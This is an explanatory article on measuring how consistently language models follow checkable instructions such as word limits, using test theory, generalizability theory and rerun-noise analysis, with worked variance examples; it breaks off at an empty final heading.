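# Measuring how consistently language models follow instructions: sampling, paraphrase and context as sources of unreliability

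## What it means to follow an instruction consistently

An instruction here means a requirement that someone can check a response against, such as answering in Korean, avoiding commas or using at most 100 words. A response complies when it satisfies the requirement. Developers usually publish how often a model complies. Consistency is a separate property, because the same model can meet a requirement once and miss it the next time, under conditions that most users would consider equivalent.

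In an invented example, someone asks a model to summarise a report in at most 100 words and gets 94. A second run, meaning another generation from the same input and settings, produces 107 words. When they paraphrase the instruction as "keep the summary to 100 words or fewer", they get 112. They then return to the original wording, but the company that operates the model has since edited the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places ahead of the user's message, and the summary is 131 words long. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, recorded compliance that changed in all three ways, in tests that include word limits.

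The user in this story cannot tell what went wrong. The responses to the paraphrase and under the edited system prompt each came from a new run, so either might have exceeded the limit even if nothing had been changed. Separating these sources of inconsistency is a measurement problem, and it starts with how a model produces text.

### Why the same input gives different responses

A model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each number by T before the conversion, so a token with number z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). In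 an invented example, the only two possible tokens at some step have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the more likely token.

Small differences in sampling can greatly affect whether a response meets a word limit, because compliance depends on the length of the whole response. A different token in the first sentence may lead the model to write a list instead of a paragraph, and the list may be thirty words longer.

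Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the variation entirely. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents (programs that carry out tasks through a series of actions). Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it, and outcomes still differed from run to run. As an explanation, they point to rounding in the hardware's arithmetic. Because of rounding, the result of a sum depends slightly on the order of addition, which can shift with the number of other requests on the server. When two tokens are nearly tied, this small difference is enough to change which one the model picks. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate working before they answer, offer no temperature setting, so the researchers had to keep the provider's defaults.

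Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* treats run-to-run noise as usually minimal for questions marked right or wrong, because most models answer them the same way each time, and as larger for open-ended writing. A word limit combines the two cases. It is scored pass or fail, but the response being scored is open-ended writing, so one cannot assume in advance that the score will stay the same from run to run.

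### IFEval and its ceiling

Most published figures on instruction following trace back to IFEval, a benchmark released in November 2023. Until then, evaluators relied on human raters, who were slow and expensive, or on a second language model, whose judgments might be wrong. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses only instructions that a short program can check. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction. One type asks for at least, around or at most a given number of words. Others forbid commas, or require a particular language, a set number of paragraphs or valid JSON, a standard data format.

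The researchers attached one to three randomly chosen instructions to a basic task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then edited each prompt by hand. They reworded the prompts because a model might otherwise score well just by handling one stock phrasing. The wording varies across the benchmark, but each prompt has only one version, so an evaluator can't compare different wordings of the same instruction.

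The scorer decides whether a response complies, and here it is a program that returns 1 or 0. Strict scoring checks the response as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also checks versions without the asterisks for bold type, without the first line or without the last, and passes the response if any version complies. It therefore passes an email that ends with the required phrase in bold, which strict scoring would fail. But it can also pass a summary that exceeds the word limit, if removing the first line brings it within the limit. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues offer loose scoring only as a complement to strict scoring.

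The figure most people quote is strict prompt-level accuracy, which counts a response as correct only if it satisfies every instruction in the prompt. GPT-4 scored 76.89% on this measure in 2023, although it satisfied 83.57% of the individual instructions. Each additional instruction makes a prompt harder to pass. If a model had an 83.57% chance of satisfying each instruction, independently of the others, it would satisfy all the instructions in a three-instruction prompt only 58% of the time (calculated here from the published rate).

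By 2025 the leading models had nearly reached the maximum score on IFEval. Dong and colleagues measured 95.9% for GPT-5 on a corrected copy of the benchmark. The original included prompts that no response could satisfy, such as one that asked the model to repeat a sentence containing commas verbatim but also forbade commas. Scores have barely changed since. LLM Reference's *IFEval*, a page that collects results largely from developers' own publications, lists a best score of 96.8% in autumn 2026, which means failing about 17 of the 541 prompts (again calculated here). LFM3, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, is just behind at 96.66%. Models still do worse on unfamiliar requirements. On IFBench, a successor with 58 new types of constraint, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is 83.3%.

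An IFEval score is an average over prompts, and some developers now average over runs too. Sarvam.ai's 96.5% on the LLM Reference page, for example, is the mean of four samples per prompt at temperature 1. Averaging over runs makes the score steadier, but it doesn't show whether the model missed the same nineteen prompts every time or a different nineteen on each run.

### True score and error

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with examinations and questionnaires early in the twentieth century, and their answer, classical test theory, still supplies the basic vocabulary. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

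X = T + E

"True" has a technical meaning here. T is the average that the score would approach if one could repeat the measurement endlessly under equally acceptable conditions. A badly designed test has true scores as well. The error averages out to zero and is uncorrelated with the true score, so the variances add, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that belongs to the true scores:

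reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that would persist if one measured again. It depends on the object of measurement, which is the set of things the scores are meant to distinguish. In psychology these are usually people. For language models they may be the models on a leaderboard or the different instructions given to one model. If, to use invented numbers, the true scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the error has one of 2, reliability is 36/(36 + 4), or 0.90. If the same test, with the same error, is given to a group whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, reliability falls to 4/(4 + 4), or 0.50. As the models on a leaderboard bunch together below the maximum score, the error therefore has to shrink as fast as the differences between them, or their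 ranking becomes increasingly random.

Nobody can observe T directly, so the classical way to estimate reliability is to measure twice. If two scores share the same true score and have independent errors of equal size, their covariance is Var(T), so the correlation between them equals the reliability. The three standard methods differ in how they obtain the second score. In a retest, people take the same test again. With parallel forms, they take another version built to be equivalent. To estimate internal consistency, the examiner splits a single test into halves, correlates the halves, and corrects for their shorter length. Cronbach's alpha, the best-known coefficient, in effect averages over all possible splits.

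*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) applies these to language models. Retesting means running the same prompt repeatedly, parallel forms are prompts with the same meaning, and internal consistency is agreement among items that address the same trait or ability. For the word limit, a retest is a rerun and a parallel form is a paraphrase.

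Classical test theory fits this problem well, with two complications. First, each paraphrase needs its own run, so a comparison between wordings includes sampling noise as well as any effect of the wording. Only a comparison with reruns of the same prompt can show how much the wording adds. Second, the edited system prompt has no obvious classical counterpart. One could call it a parallel form, but only after deciding that responses in a schoolteacher's style and in the default style should obey the limit equally well. Classical test theory puts all such influences into a single error term, E, while its successor, generalizability theory, divides that term by source.

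A benchmark score can be stable even when individual responses are not, because it averages over many items. In a simulation in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, a single graded response had a reliability of about 0.09. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k such items together as kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of one item. For a hundred items, this comes to 0.91 (calculated here). Someone who asks for one summary of at most 100 words doesn't benefit from this averaging.

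### Consistent is not the same as correct

A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable, as the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter notes, but inaccurate. Similarly, a model that exceeds the word limit every time fails to follow the instruction, yet a measure of consistency alone would give it a perfect score.

If a pass/fail score is 1 when a response complies and 0 when it doesn't, the mean score is p, the probability that a response complies. Squaring changes neither 1 nor 0, so the mean of the squared score is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variance is zero when the model always or never complies, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the model complies half the time (p = 0.5).

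Rabanser and colleagues base their consistency score on this fact. For each task they divide the variance by 0.25 and subtract the result from 1, which simplifies to (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1. They describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts out of five, which gives a score of 0.04 by their formula. With so few runs, however, the formula overstates consistency on average. A task with a true pass rate of one half should score 0, but over five runs it would score 0.2 on average (calculated here).

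Three invented models, each given 100 instructions, show that consistency and correctness are different properties. Model A complies with the same 60 instructions on every run. Model B has a 60% chance of complying with each instruction on each run. Model C never complies.

| Model | Average compliance | Variance between instructions | Variance between runs | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
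| A | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A and B have the same average and the same total variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The share of that variance that lies between instructions is the reliability with which one run separates easy instructions from hard ones. It is 1 for A, where all the variance is between instructions, and 0 for B, where all of it is between runs. For C it is undefined, because C has no variance and the ratio is 0/0. An evaluator who collects one response per instruction will see around 60 passes from both A and B and cannot tell which model is which.

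This affects how to read the top of the IFEval table, where the three best listed scores lie within 0.3 points of each other. For a model averaging 96.8%, the standard error from rerunning all 541 prompts could be anywhere from zero, if the same prompts fail every time, to about 0.8 points, if every prompt is equally likely to fail (calculated here from p(1 − p)). The averages alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the top three would keep their order in a rerun.

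Rabanser and colleagues prefer model A's failures, because developers can find a fixed set of faults and repair them or add guardrails. That seems right for an agent that acts unsupervised. It is less clearly right for a word limit, where a program can count the words and ask for another attempt. Five attempts by model B would include at least one compliant response 99% of the time, while model A would fail every attempt at the 40 instructions it gets wrong.

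They also argue that consistency needs to be measured separately from capability. They grant that a model that never fails would be consistent, but deny that current models are close to that point on realistic tasks. The case for separate measurement is weaker on IFEval, where a model that complies 97% of the time can't vary much, than on IFBench, where 83% compliance leaves more room for inconsistency. Neither benchmark varies the wording or surrounding context of a given instruction.

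Researchers hold five competing views on what to measure instead. The first is to estimate, in a single study, how much each source contributes to the variance. The second is to repeat the same run, because no comparison is meaningful until the noise between identical runs is known. The third is to vary the wording, since real users never phrase a request the way a benchmark does. The fourth is to vary the context, meaning the system prompts, documents and earlier turns that surround an instruction in practice. The fifth is to check the scorer first, because a program that miscounts words can make a consistent model look erratic.

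## The case for splitting the variance by source: generalizability theory

Generalizability theory splits the single error term of classical test theory into separate terms for each source of error and for combinations of sources. An evaluator who knows only that a model is inconsistent can't tell whether to use the next thousand test calls for reruns, new wordings or new system prompts. Studying each source separately would miss interactions between them, such as a paraphrase that fails only under a particular system prompt.

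Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out the full theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). The testing reference work *Educational Measurement* (2026) still treats it as one of three main theories of measurement error, alongside classical test theory and item response theory. Generalizability theory uses the arithmetic of analysis of variance but not its significance tests, as Brennan (2003) explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*. With enough runs, almost any change of wording will have a statistically significant effect, but reliability depends on how large that effect is compared with the differences the evaluator wants to detect.

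### Decisions before any data

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which instructions a model follows well and which badly. Instructions are then the object of measurement. Wording, context and run are facets, meaning conditions of measurement that could have been different. The scorer is also a facet, but it stays constant in this example because one program checks every response. The evaluator also has to specify which wordings and contexts would be acceptable substitutes for the ones used, and these make up the universe of admissible observations.

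Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, leaves that choice entirely to the investigator. One investigator might accept only college instructors with doctorates in English as raters of essays, while another wants high-school teachers. A reliability figure for one universe may be of little interest to someone concerned with the other. Similarly, a bank that runs a language model under one system prompt needs to know how consistently the model follows instructions under that prompt, whereas a laboratory that releases a model to the public needs to know how consistent it is under system prompts the laboratory has never seen. Deciding which paraphrases to admit raises other difficulties.

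A facet is random if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the conditions tested, and fixed if those conditions are the only ones of interest. Context is random for the laboratory and fixed for the bank. Hardly anyone draws wordings or contexts at random from a complete list, but Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, allows a facet to count as random if the evaluator would be willing to exchange the conditions used for others. At least one facet has to be random, because if every facet is fixed, there is nothing to generalise to and the error is zero by definition. When a model samples its text, the run is always a random facet.

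The design also depends on which facets can be crossed. Contexts are crossed with instructions if every instruction appears in every context. Wordings are nested within instructions because each wording belongs to only one instruction, as "keep the summary to 100 words or fewer" belongs only to the word limit. Runs are nested within each combination of instruction, wording and context, known as a cell, because the third run of one prompt shares only its number with the third run of another. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to a software package for evaluating AI systems, instead crosses runs with everything else and gives each run number its own effect across all cases. That would suit runs from different days, if the provider might have changed the model in between, but it doesn't suit independent samples.

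### The model and its components

For one language model, the score from run r of wording w of instruction i in context c is

X(iwcr) = μ + ν(i) + ν(w:i) + ν(c) + ν(ic) + ν(wc:i) + ν(r:iwc)

where μ is the average over the whole universe, each ν is a deviation that averages zero, and the colon means "within". The sum μ + ν(i) is the instruction's universe score, the average that the model would reach on it over all admissible wordings, contexts and runs. It takes the place of the true score in classical theory. The term ν(w:i) is the distance between the average for one wording and the average for its instruction, and the remaining terms follow the same pattern. Deviations defined this way are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

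σ²(X) = σ²(i) + σ²(w:i) + σ²(c) + σ²(ic) + σ²(wc:i) + σ²(r:iwc)

Each term on the right is a variance component. The values in this table are invented, and the calculations that follow use them.

| Component | What it reflects | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | The model follows some instructions more often than others | 0.060 | 40% |
| w:i | Some wordings of an instruction work better than others | 0.020 | 13% |
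| c | Some contexts raise or lower compliance with every instruction | 0.002 | 1% |
| i×c | A context helps some instructions and hurts others | 0.015 | 10% |
| wc:i | A wording works in one context and fails in another | 0.008 | 5% |
| r:iwc | The same prompt succeeds on one run and fails on the next | 0.045 | 30% |
| Total | | 0.150 | 100% |

Taking square roots converts these variances to percentage points. Universe scores have a standard deviation of about 24 points between instructions, and changing the wording typically moves an instruction's compliance by about 14 points. The context effect common to all instructions is under 5 points, but the interaction of instruction and context is about 12. An evaluator who compared only average compliance under two system prompts would therefore see little difference, even though compliance had risen considerably for some instructions and fallen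 considerably for others.

When scores are 1 or 0, the total variance and the run component can also be related to compliance rates. A total variance of 0.150 implies that the model complies about 82% of the time, since 0.82 × 0.18 is about 0.15. The run component is the average of p(1 − p) over all cells, where p is the model's probability of complying in a given cell. Its value of 0.045 is roughly what a cell contributes when the model complies either 95% or 5% of the time.

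When each instruction has its own paraphrases, the wording component σ²(w:i) is the sum of two components that a crossed design would separate. In a crossed design, an evaluator would write every instruction in the same styles, for example as a polite request, a bare command, a question and a bullet point. One component would then measure how much style matters on average across instructions, and the other how much the effect of style varies between instructions.

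### Estimating the components

A G-study (generalizability study) collects the data for these estimates. In its fullest form, each instruction has several wordings, each wording appears in every context, and each combination, or cell, gets several runs. The spread among reruns within a cell estimates σ²(r:iwc) directly. The average of three reruns has a third of that variance, or 0.015 in the example. If cell averages vary by 0.023 after the evaluator has allowed for instruction, wording and context, subtracting 0.015 leaves 0.008 for σ²(wc:i). Similar subtractions give the other components. Sampling error sometimes makes an estimate negative, which a variance cannot be, and Shavelson describes the usual remedy of setting it to zero.

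A design with fewer levels can't separate some of the components. With one run per cell, a real interaction can't be distinguished from random variation between runs, as Stanford AIMS Lab shows for models answering test questions. A benchmark with one wording per instruction mixes the variance due to wording with the variance due to instruction. In the example, it would report 0.080 as the variance between instructions, although a quarter of that comes from the choice of wording. IFEval, scored once per prompt under a single system prompt, merges every component except σ²(c), which it can't estimate.

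### Two kinds of error, two coefficients

Evaluators usually average scores over n_w wordings, n_c contexts and n_r runs per cell, and the remaining error depends on how they use the average.

To judge whether a model follows the word limit at least 90% of the time, we need the absolute error, Δ, which is the distance between the observed average and the universe score. Every component except σ²(i) contributes to it. To judge only whether the model follows the word limit more reliably than the ban on commas, we need the relative error, δ, which excludes shifts common to all instructions. The context effect ν(c) drops out because all instructions share the same contexts. The wording effects stay because each instruction has its own wordings, and a wording that happens to raise compliance improves only that instruction's position.

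Averaging over n independent draws divides a variance by n, so

σ²(δ) = σ²(w:i)/n_w + σ²(ic)/n_c + σ²(wc:i)/(n_w n_c) + σ²(r:iwc)/(n_w n_c n_r)

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(c)/n_c

The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², uses relative error, and the dependability coefficient, Φ, uses absolute error:

Eρ² = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(δ))

Φ = σ²(i) / (σ²(i) + σ²(Δ))

Φ can never exceed Eρ². The names vary in practice. Stanford AIMS Lab uses "generalizability coefficient" both for a ratio that counts differences in item difficulty as error and for one that doesn't, so anyone comparing published values should check the formula. Eρ² is approximately the expected correlation between two sets of scores if someone repeated the whole measurement with fresh wordings, contexts and runs.

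A D-study (decision study) uses these formulas to predict the reliability of a planned design from its numbers of wordings, contexts and runs. For a single call (one request and one response), the relative error in the example is 0.020 + 0.015 + 0.008 + 0.045 = 0.088, and Eρ² is 0.060/0.148, or about 0.41.

| Design (invented components) | Calls per instruction | Eρ² | Φ | Absolute standard error |
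|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 30 points |
| Ten reruns of one prompt | 10 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 22 points |
| Five wordings × two contexts, one run each | 10 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 13 points |

Ten reruns cut the run component from 0.045 to 0.0045 but leave the other 0.043 of relative error unchanged. Even an unlimited number of reruns would raise Eρ² only to 0.060/0.103, or 0.58. Spreading the ten calls over five wordings and two contexts reduces every error term.

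The Spearman–Brown formula would have predicted 0.87 for ten calls, because it divides all the error by ten. That figure is right only if each call uses a different wording and context. Such a design makes good use of ten calls but can't show which source caused a failure. Brennan's 2003 paper reports the same kind of overestimate in data from the California Assessment Program, in which students did five science tasks and three raters scored each one. With one rater, the coefficient was 0.70. Spearman–Brown predicts 0.82 for twice as many ratings, but adding a second rater raised it only to 0.72, because most of the error came from students doing well on some tasks and badly on others.

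These coefficients also depend on the universe of generalisation. The bank with one permanent system prompt treats context as fixed, so the interaction of instruction and context counts as signal, which brings the signal to 0.060 + 0.015 = 0.075. With ten wordings run once each under that prompt, the bank's coefficient is 0.91. The same ten responses per instruction would give the laboratory a coefficient of 0.73, because it wants to generalise to other system prompts.

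Brennan wants the error variances reported with the coefficients because the coefficients don't show how large the error is. Even the spread-out design leaves a standard error of 13 percentage points on each instruction's compliance rate. That may be precise enough to identify the instructions a model handles worst, but not to certify that it obeys a word limit 90% of the time.

### What a correlation between reruns leaves out

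Most evaluators who check reliability at all run the same prompts twice and correlate the scores. With the invented variance components and one context for the whole test, that correlation is about 0.70, compared with 0.41 for a single call. Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different universes of generalization.

As in any retest, the correlation is the covariance between the two runs divided by the variance of one, and every effect that the runs share enters the covariance. The runs share the instruction, the wording, the context and the way these combine. If the evaluator picked a wording of the word limit that the model follows easily, both runs benefit, and that luck raises the correlation as if it were a stable property of the instruction. The covariance is therefore 0.060 + 0.020 + 0.015 + 0.008 = 0.103, and dividing by 0.148 gives 0.70. The common context effect, 0.002,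 appears in neither number because it is the same for every instruction. Averaging ten reruns makes the correlation more misleading, since two such averages would correlate at 0.96 while the generalizability coefficient is only 0.56.

Brennan describes an analysis by Michael Kane, from 1982, that shows exactly how the two figures relate. A score supports an inference first to the average for this particular prompt, and from there to the average for the instruction over all prompts. The coefficients for the two steps multiply:

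0.70 × 0.58 = 0.41

Rerunning a prompt improves only the first factor. The second factor, 0.060/0.103, depends on how much of the stable difference between prompts comes from the instruction itself. Larger wording effects raise the rerun correlation and lower the second factor, so a test can look more reliable because its results depend more on an arbitrary choice of words.

The California data show the same gap. Brennan's variance components imply that two raters scoring the same student on the same task would correlate at about 0.84, but a score from one task and one rater has a generalizability coefficient of about 0.32 (both calculated here). The raters agreed well about how a student had done on a task, but a student's performance on one task predicted little about their performance on others.

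The rerun correlation of 0.70 is the right figure for a product that sends the model one fixed prompt in one fixed context. But it is a mistake to quote it as a measure of how reliably a model follows an instruction when users will phrase that instruction in their own way.

### When models are the object of measurement

A leaderboard compares models, not instructions. The theory accommodates this through what Shavelson calls the principle of symmetry, due to Cardinet, Tourneur and Allal, which allows any facet to become the object of measurement. With m for models, and with every model receiving the same prompts, the universe-score variance is σ²(m) and the relative error becomes

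σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/n_i + σ²(mc)/n_c + σ²(mw:i)/(n_i n_w) + σ²(mic)/(n_i n_c) + σ²(mwc:i)/(n_i n_w n_c) + σ²(r:miwc)/(n_i n_w n_c n_r)

The variance between instructions, which was the signal, is now a nuisance. It doesn't affect the ranking, because a hard instruction is hard for every model, but it does affect absolute scores. A benchmark with easier instructions would raise every model's percentage. Absolute error therefore adds σ²(i)/n_i, σ²(c)/n_c, σ²(w:i)/(n_i n_w), σ²(ic)/(n_i n_c) and σ²(wc:i)/(n_i n_w n_c). Wording also affects the ranking much less, because a clumsy paraphrase lowers the scores of all the models that receive it. Only σ²(mw:i), the extent to which it lowers some models' scores more than others', can change their order.

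Most of the error terms have n_i in the denominator, and n_i is usually large. On a benchmark as long as IFEval, the effects of individual wordings therefore mostly average out of a model's total score. Adding prompts doesn't shrink the term σ²(mc)/n_c. If a benchmark tests every prompt under one default system prompt, n_c is 1, and a model that happens to suit that default keeps its advantage however many prompts are added. As a hypothetical example, if the models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and the interaction of model and context has one of 2 points, then even a benchmark with infinitely many prompts but a single context has a coefficient of at most 9/(9 + 4), or 0.69, for ranking models across contexts. A single-context benchmark can't show whether σ²(mc) is actually large.

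### Kishore's worked example

The most direct recent demonstration is *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial for applied linguists on using language models as scorers. The objects of measurement are 120 short texts in which learners of English ask a professor for more time, each rated for appropriateness from 0 to 5. Three models rated each text five times under each of four versions of the same rubric, for a total of 7,200 ratings. Because the same rubric versions apply to every text, prompts are crossed with the objects of measurement here rather than nested within them.

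The customary check, agreement across the five runs, gave high values. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94 for each combination of model and rubric version, with a median of 0.93. When Kishore counted models and rubric versions as sources of error, a single rating from a single configuration had a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.67. The largest source of error was disagreement between the models about which texts were better, which accounted for 9.5% of the variance, compared with 6.7% for run-to-run variation. Treating all the prompt and model interactions as signal gives 0.93 again, so the high agreement came from mistaking these interactions for signal, as with the rerun correlation above.

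In the D-study, varying the rubric and the model improves reliability more than repeating runs. Five runs of one configuration raise the generalizability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78. Four calls give 0.84 with four rubric versions and one model, and 0.88 with two versions and two models. Reaching the 0.93 suggested by the first check takes twelve calls, with all four versions and all three models. If a researcher treats the three models as fixed, the coefficient for those twelve calls rises to 0.98, but it then applies only to judgments by those three models.

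All these data are simulated with variances that Kishore chose, so the small benefit of extra runs is an assumption of the example, not a finding about language models. The simulation does show that rerun agreement of 0.93 can occur alongside much lower reliability across configurations. The size of that gap for real instructions depends on their actual variance components.

### Objections and replies

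A variance estimated from only three or four conditions is very imprecise, as Cronbach and colleagues warned for studies with a couple of raters or occasions. Kishore estimates the variance component for differences in severity between the three models at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends using six to ten vetted paraphrases, since these take little effort to write. Where more levels are unavailable, Kishore recommends using Bayesian estimates or treating the facet as fixed and narrowing the claims accordingly.

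The problem is less serious for some components than for others. In the design for instructions, each instruction provides its own comparison between wordings, so 100 instructions with three wordings each give 200 degrees of freedom for estimating σ²(w:i). Only the estimate of σ²(c) depends solely on the number of contexts, and σ²(c) affects only absolute error. Kishore's results follow this pattern, with an interaction between texts and models of 0.154 and an interval of only 0.126 to 0.191, even with just three models. That interval still depends on the assumption that the three models are typical. Similarly, testing many instructions under two mild system prompts doesn't show how well a model would follow them under a hostile one.

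Another objection is that adding and subtracting variances assumes equal intervals between scores, so that the step from 1 to 2 on a rating scale is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Stanford AIMS Lab considers this assumption usually defensible with five or more roughly even categories. Otherwise, it suggests a model in which thresholds divide an underlying continuous quality into ratings, and the variance components describe that quality. Kishore likewise advises checking the results against an ordinal model, especially when many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale. Pass/fail scores have only one interval, so they can't be unevenly spaced, but their variance depends on their average, which is a separate problem.

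The theory also assumes that universe scores stay constant. If a provider updates a model halfway through a study, the change will appear as disagreement between runs or occasions, and Shavelson concedes that generalizability theory has limited ways to distinguish real change from random fluctuation. Collecting the data over a short period and recording the exact model version, as Kishore recommends, avoids most of this problem within the study, but the variance components may not hold for the next version.

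The most serious limitation of these coefficients is that, like any measure of consistency, they don't show whether the scores are right. Kishore introduced such an error in a simulation by making the models, but not the human raters, add 0.23 points for each standard deviation of text length. Because every model and rubric version shared this bias, it counted as a real difference between texts and raised the generalizability coefficient. Checking agreement with the human raters didn't expose the bias either, since the averaged model scores correlated with theirs at 0.88 and met the usual benchmarks.

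Something similar happens with real models. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with trained experts' ratings. Hardy and Kim then measured how far each rating departed from the pupils' actual learning gains and split the variance of that error by source. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of it. Combining models by unanimous vote made the ratings a worse guide to learning, so adding models would have increased agreement without improving accuracy.

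Defenders of the theory accept this limitation but point out that its extent depends on the study's design. If scorers differ in their errors, a study with more than one scorer can detect the difference, because it then has its own variance component. But no study, however large, can detect an error shared by every admissible scorer without outside evidence. Kishore's own procedure supplies some of that evidence. People rate a subsample, and the researcher tests whether the gap between human and model scores grows with a feature that should not matter. This test revealed the planted preference for length.

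## The case for repeated runs: sampling noise and test-retest reliability

Run-to-run noise is part of every score an evaluator collects, including scores meant to measure something else. With the invented variance components from the previous section, an evaluator who sends each instruction once in each of two wordings would see the result change between pass and fail for about 15% of instructions. Two runs of exactly the same prompt would disagree for 9% of instructions, because runs of a prompt with pass probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which averages to twice the run component of 0.045. So more than half of the apparent wording effect would have occurred with no change of wording.

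Advocates of repeated runs conclude that evaluators should measure sampling noise first and average it away where they can. Reruns also use the same prompt each time, so evaluators don't have to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing, as they do with paraphrases.

### Noise between questions and noise between runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score on question i is s = x + ε, where x is the average the model would reach on that question over endless runs and ε is the deviation of one run. The law of total variance then splits the variance of the scores into two parts:

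Var(s) = Var(x) + E[σ²(i)]

Here σ²(i) is the variance between runs on question i, and E is the average over questions. Dividing Var(s) by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the benchmark score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part of Var(s) data noise and the second prediction noise. Prediction noise is the run component of generalizability theory. Data noise contains everything that stays the same when someone reruns a prompt, so it combines the effects of instruction, wording and context.

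Data noise counts as error only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the questions tested. Wang gives the example of a driving test with published questions, where data noise is not error because the candidate needs to know only those questions.

Running each question K times and averaging the results divides the prediction noise by K and leaves the data noise unchanged. Miller gives the example of pass/fail questions whose pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data noise, Var(x), is then 1/12 and the prediction noise is 1/6, or two-thirds of the total. Two runs per question reduce the total variance by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths, and more runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. The gain depends on the ratio of prediction noise to data noise, which an evaluator can estimate from a pilot with two runs per question.

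Reruns don't count as extra questions, however. Model A in the opening section complies with the same 60 of 100 instructions on every run. Ten runs would produce 1,000 responses, and treating these as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The correct figure is still 4.9, because the extra 900 responses contain no new information (both calculated here). Miller therefore averages the runs for each question and computes the standard error from those averages. Related questions need a similar correction. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

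### Comparing two models on the same questions

Run noise matters most when an evaluator compares two models. If both answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract their scores question by question, which removes the difficulty the questions have for both. Wang applies the law of total variance to this difference:

Var(A − B) = Var(E[A] − E[B]) + E[Var(A) + Var(B)]

The first variance on the right is taken across questions, and the others are taken across runs. The first term is small when the same questions are hard for both models. The second term is the sum of the two models' prediction noise, because their runs are independent. Pairing therefore reduces the data noise but not the prediction noise of either model.

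Wang computed these variances for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, a method Wang calls all-pairs comparison, and found that paired prediction noise usually exceeded paired data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to data noise was typically less than half of that due to prediction noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software-repair tasks, the standard error due to data noise was about a sixth of that due to prediction noise.

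Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, a programming benchmark of 164 questions, and two models that each solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference significant at p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

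With pairing or averaging alone, differences of less than 8 points are undetectable. Using both lowers the smallest detectable difference to 2–4 points, because each reduces noise that the other leaves.

The total noise in a paired comparison is also predictable. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on one question is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. If this holds for IFEval, two models near 96.8% with one run each would have to differ by about 1.5 points for the difference to be significant (calculated here), but only 0.3 points separate the top three.

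All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the finding may not carry over to compliance with instructions. It also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a benchmark about the behaviour of short programs, prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Total variance can stay the same when the temperature is lowered, as an example from Miller shows. Suppose a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its probability of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0 it always gives the more likely answer, so it always passes a question it used to get right 51% of the time and always fails one it got right 49% of the time. The prediction noise of 1/6 disappears, but the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so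 the total is still 1/4. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In tests of instruction following, a low temperature can make reruns agree perfectly even when the model was almost equally likely to pass or fail at temperature 1, and a slight rewording might reverse the result.

Evaluators commonly estimate noise by running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the overall scores. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions and five runs, the variance estimate from this method was about 500 times more variable than one based on the spread between runs within each question.

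### The probability of complying every time

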